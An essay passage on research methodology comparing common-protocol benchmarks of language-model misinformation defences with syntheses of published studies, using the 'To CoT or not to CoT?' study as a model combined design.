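A common-protocol test removes the differences in judges, questions and baselines that make published gains hard to compare, but its results depend on one choice of each. If the judge favours short answers, every comparison has that bias, and there is no second study with a different judge to reveal it. The results for PriorityGoal show that a conclusion from one model can fail badly on another.

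The team may also run other people's methods badly. The developers of a defence know which settings matter, while a team that runs 29 of them has little time for each. PPL's refusals could come from the method itself or from a threshold that was too strict for this kind of text. The team could ask the developers to approve the settings before the final run, and publish any objections. This matters more when the team is also testing its own method, as Zheng and colleagues do. Tests by a team with no method in the comparison would be more convincing, but benchmark papers often introduce a new method.

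*When LLM Defenses Backfire* appeared in July 2026 but tests models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Older open models are cheap to run and researchers can access their parameters, so there are good practical reasons to use them. But a developer with a 2026 model still has to guess whether the results apply to it. If the team publishes its code, others can repeat the test on new models, which would probably be more useful than testing another 20 defences on the old ones.

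A synthesis of published studies can cover dozens of models, topics and judges just by drawing on existing papers, and it can show how far an effect varies between them. It includes defences run by the people who understand them best, but also those people's weak baselines and unreported failures. It also can't separate a method's effect from other differences between papers. We would trust a common test more to show which defence works better under the tested conditions, and a synthesis more to show whether a kind of defence usually helps, provided that its studies used fair baselines.

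### A design that uses both

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected results from more than 100 papers that compared this with answering directly, and sorted the results by type of task. They then ran the same comparison themselves on 20 datasets with 14 models.

The review of papers and the experiments both found that chain-of-thought helped a great deal with mathematics and formal logic, and much less with other tasks. The experiments also allowed comparisons between individual questions, which average scores do not. On MMLU, answers with and without chain-of-thought were almost equally accurate unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from calculation.

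The result is from 2024, and many newer models reason before answering without being prompted to, so it is a poor guide to current systems. The design is still worth copying, because the literature showed that the pattern wasn't peculiar to 14 models and the experiments showed that it didn't come from differences between papers.

A team could first group published results on misinformation defences by outcome, family of method and type of question, comparing each result with its own undefended baseline. This synthesis would show where the evidence is thin and where studies disagree most. The team would then run two or three methods from each family under one protocol, mainly in those areas. It should also include a few cases where published results agree, to check that it is running the methods properly.

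Suppose published papers report that self-checking prompts reduce the rate of false answers by an average of 10 points, but the team's re-run finds a reduction of 3 points on similar questions with an equally tuned baseline. Newer models or a stricter judge could explain some of the difference. The team can test this by running the original baseline and the original judge on its own questions. The remaining gap is a rough estimate of how much selective reporting added to the published average.
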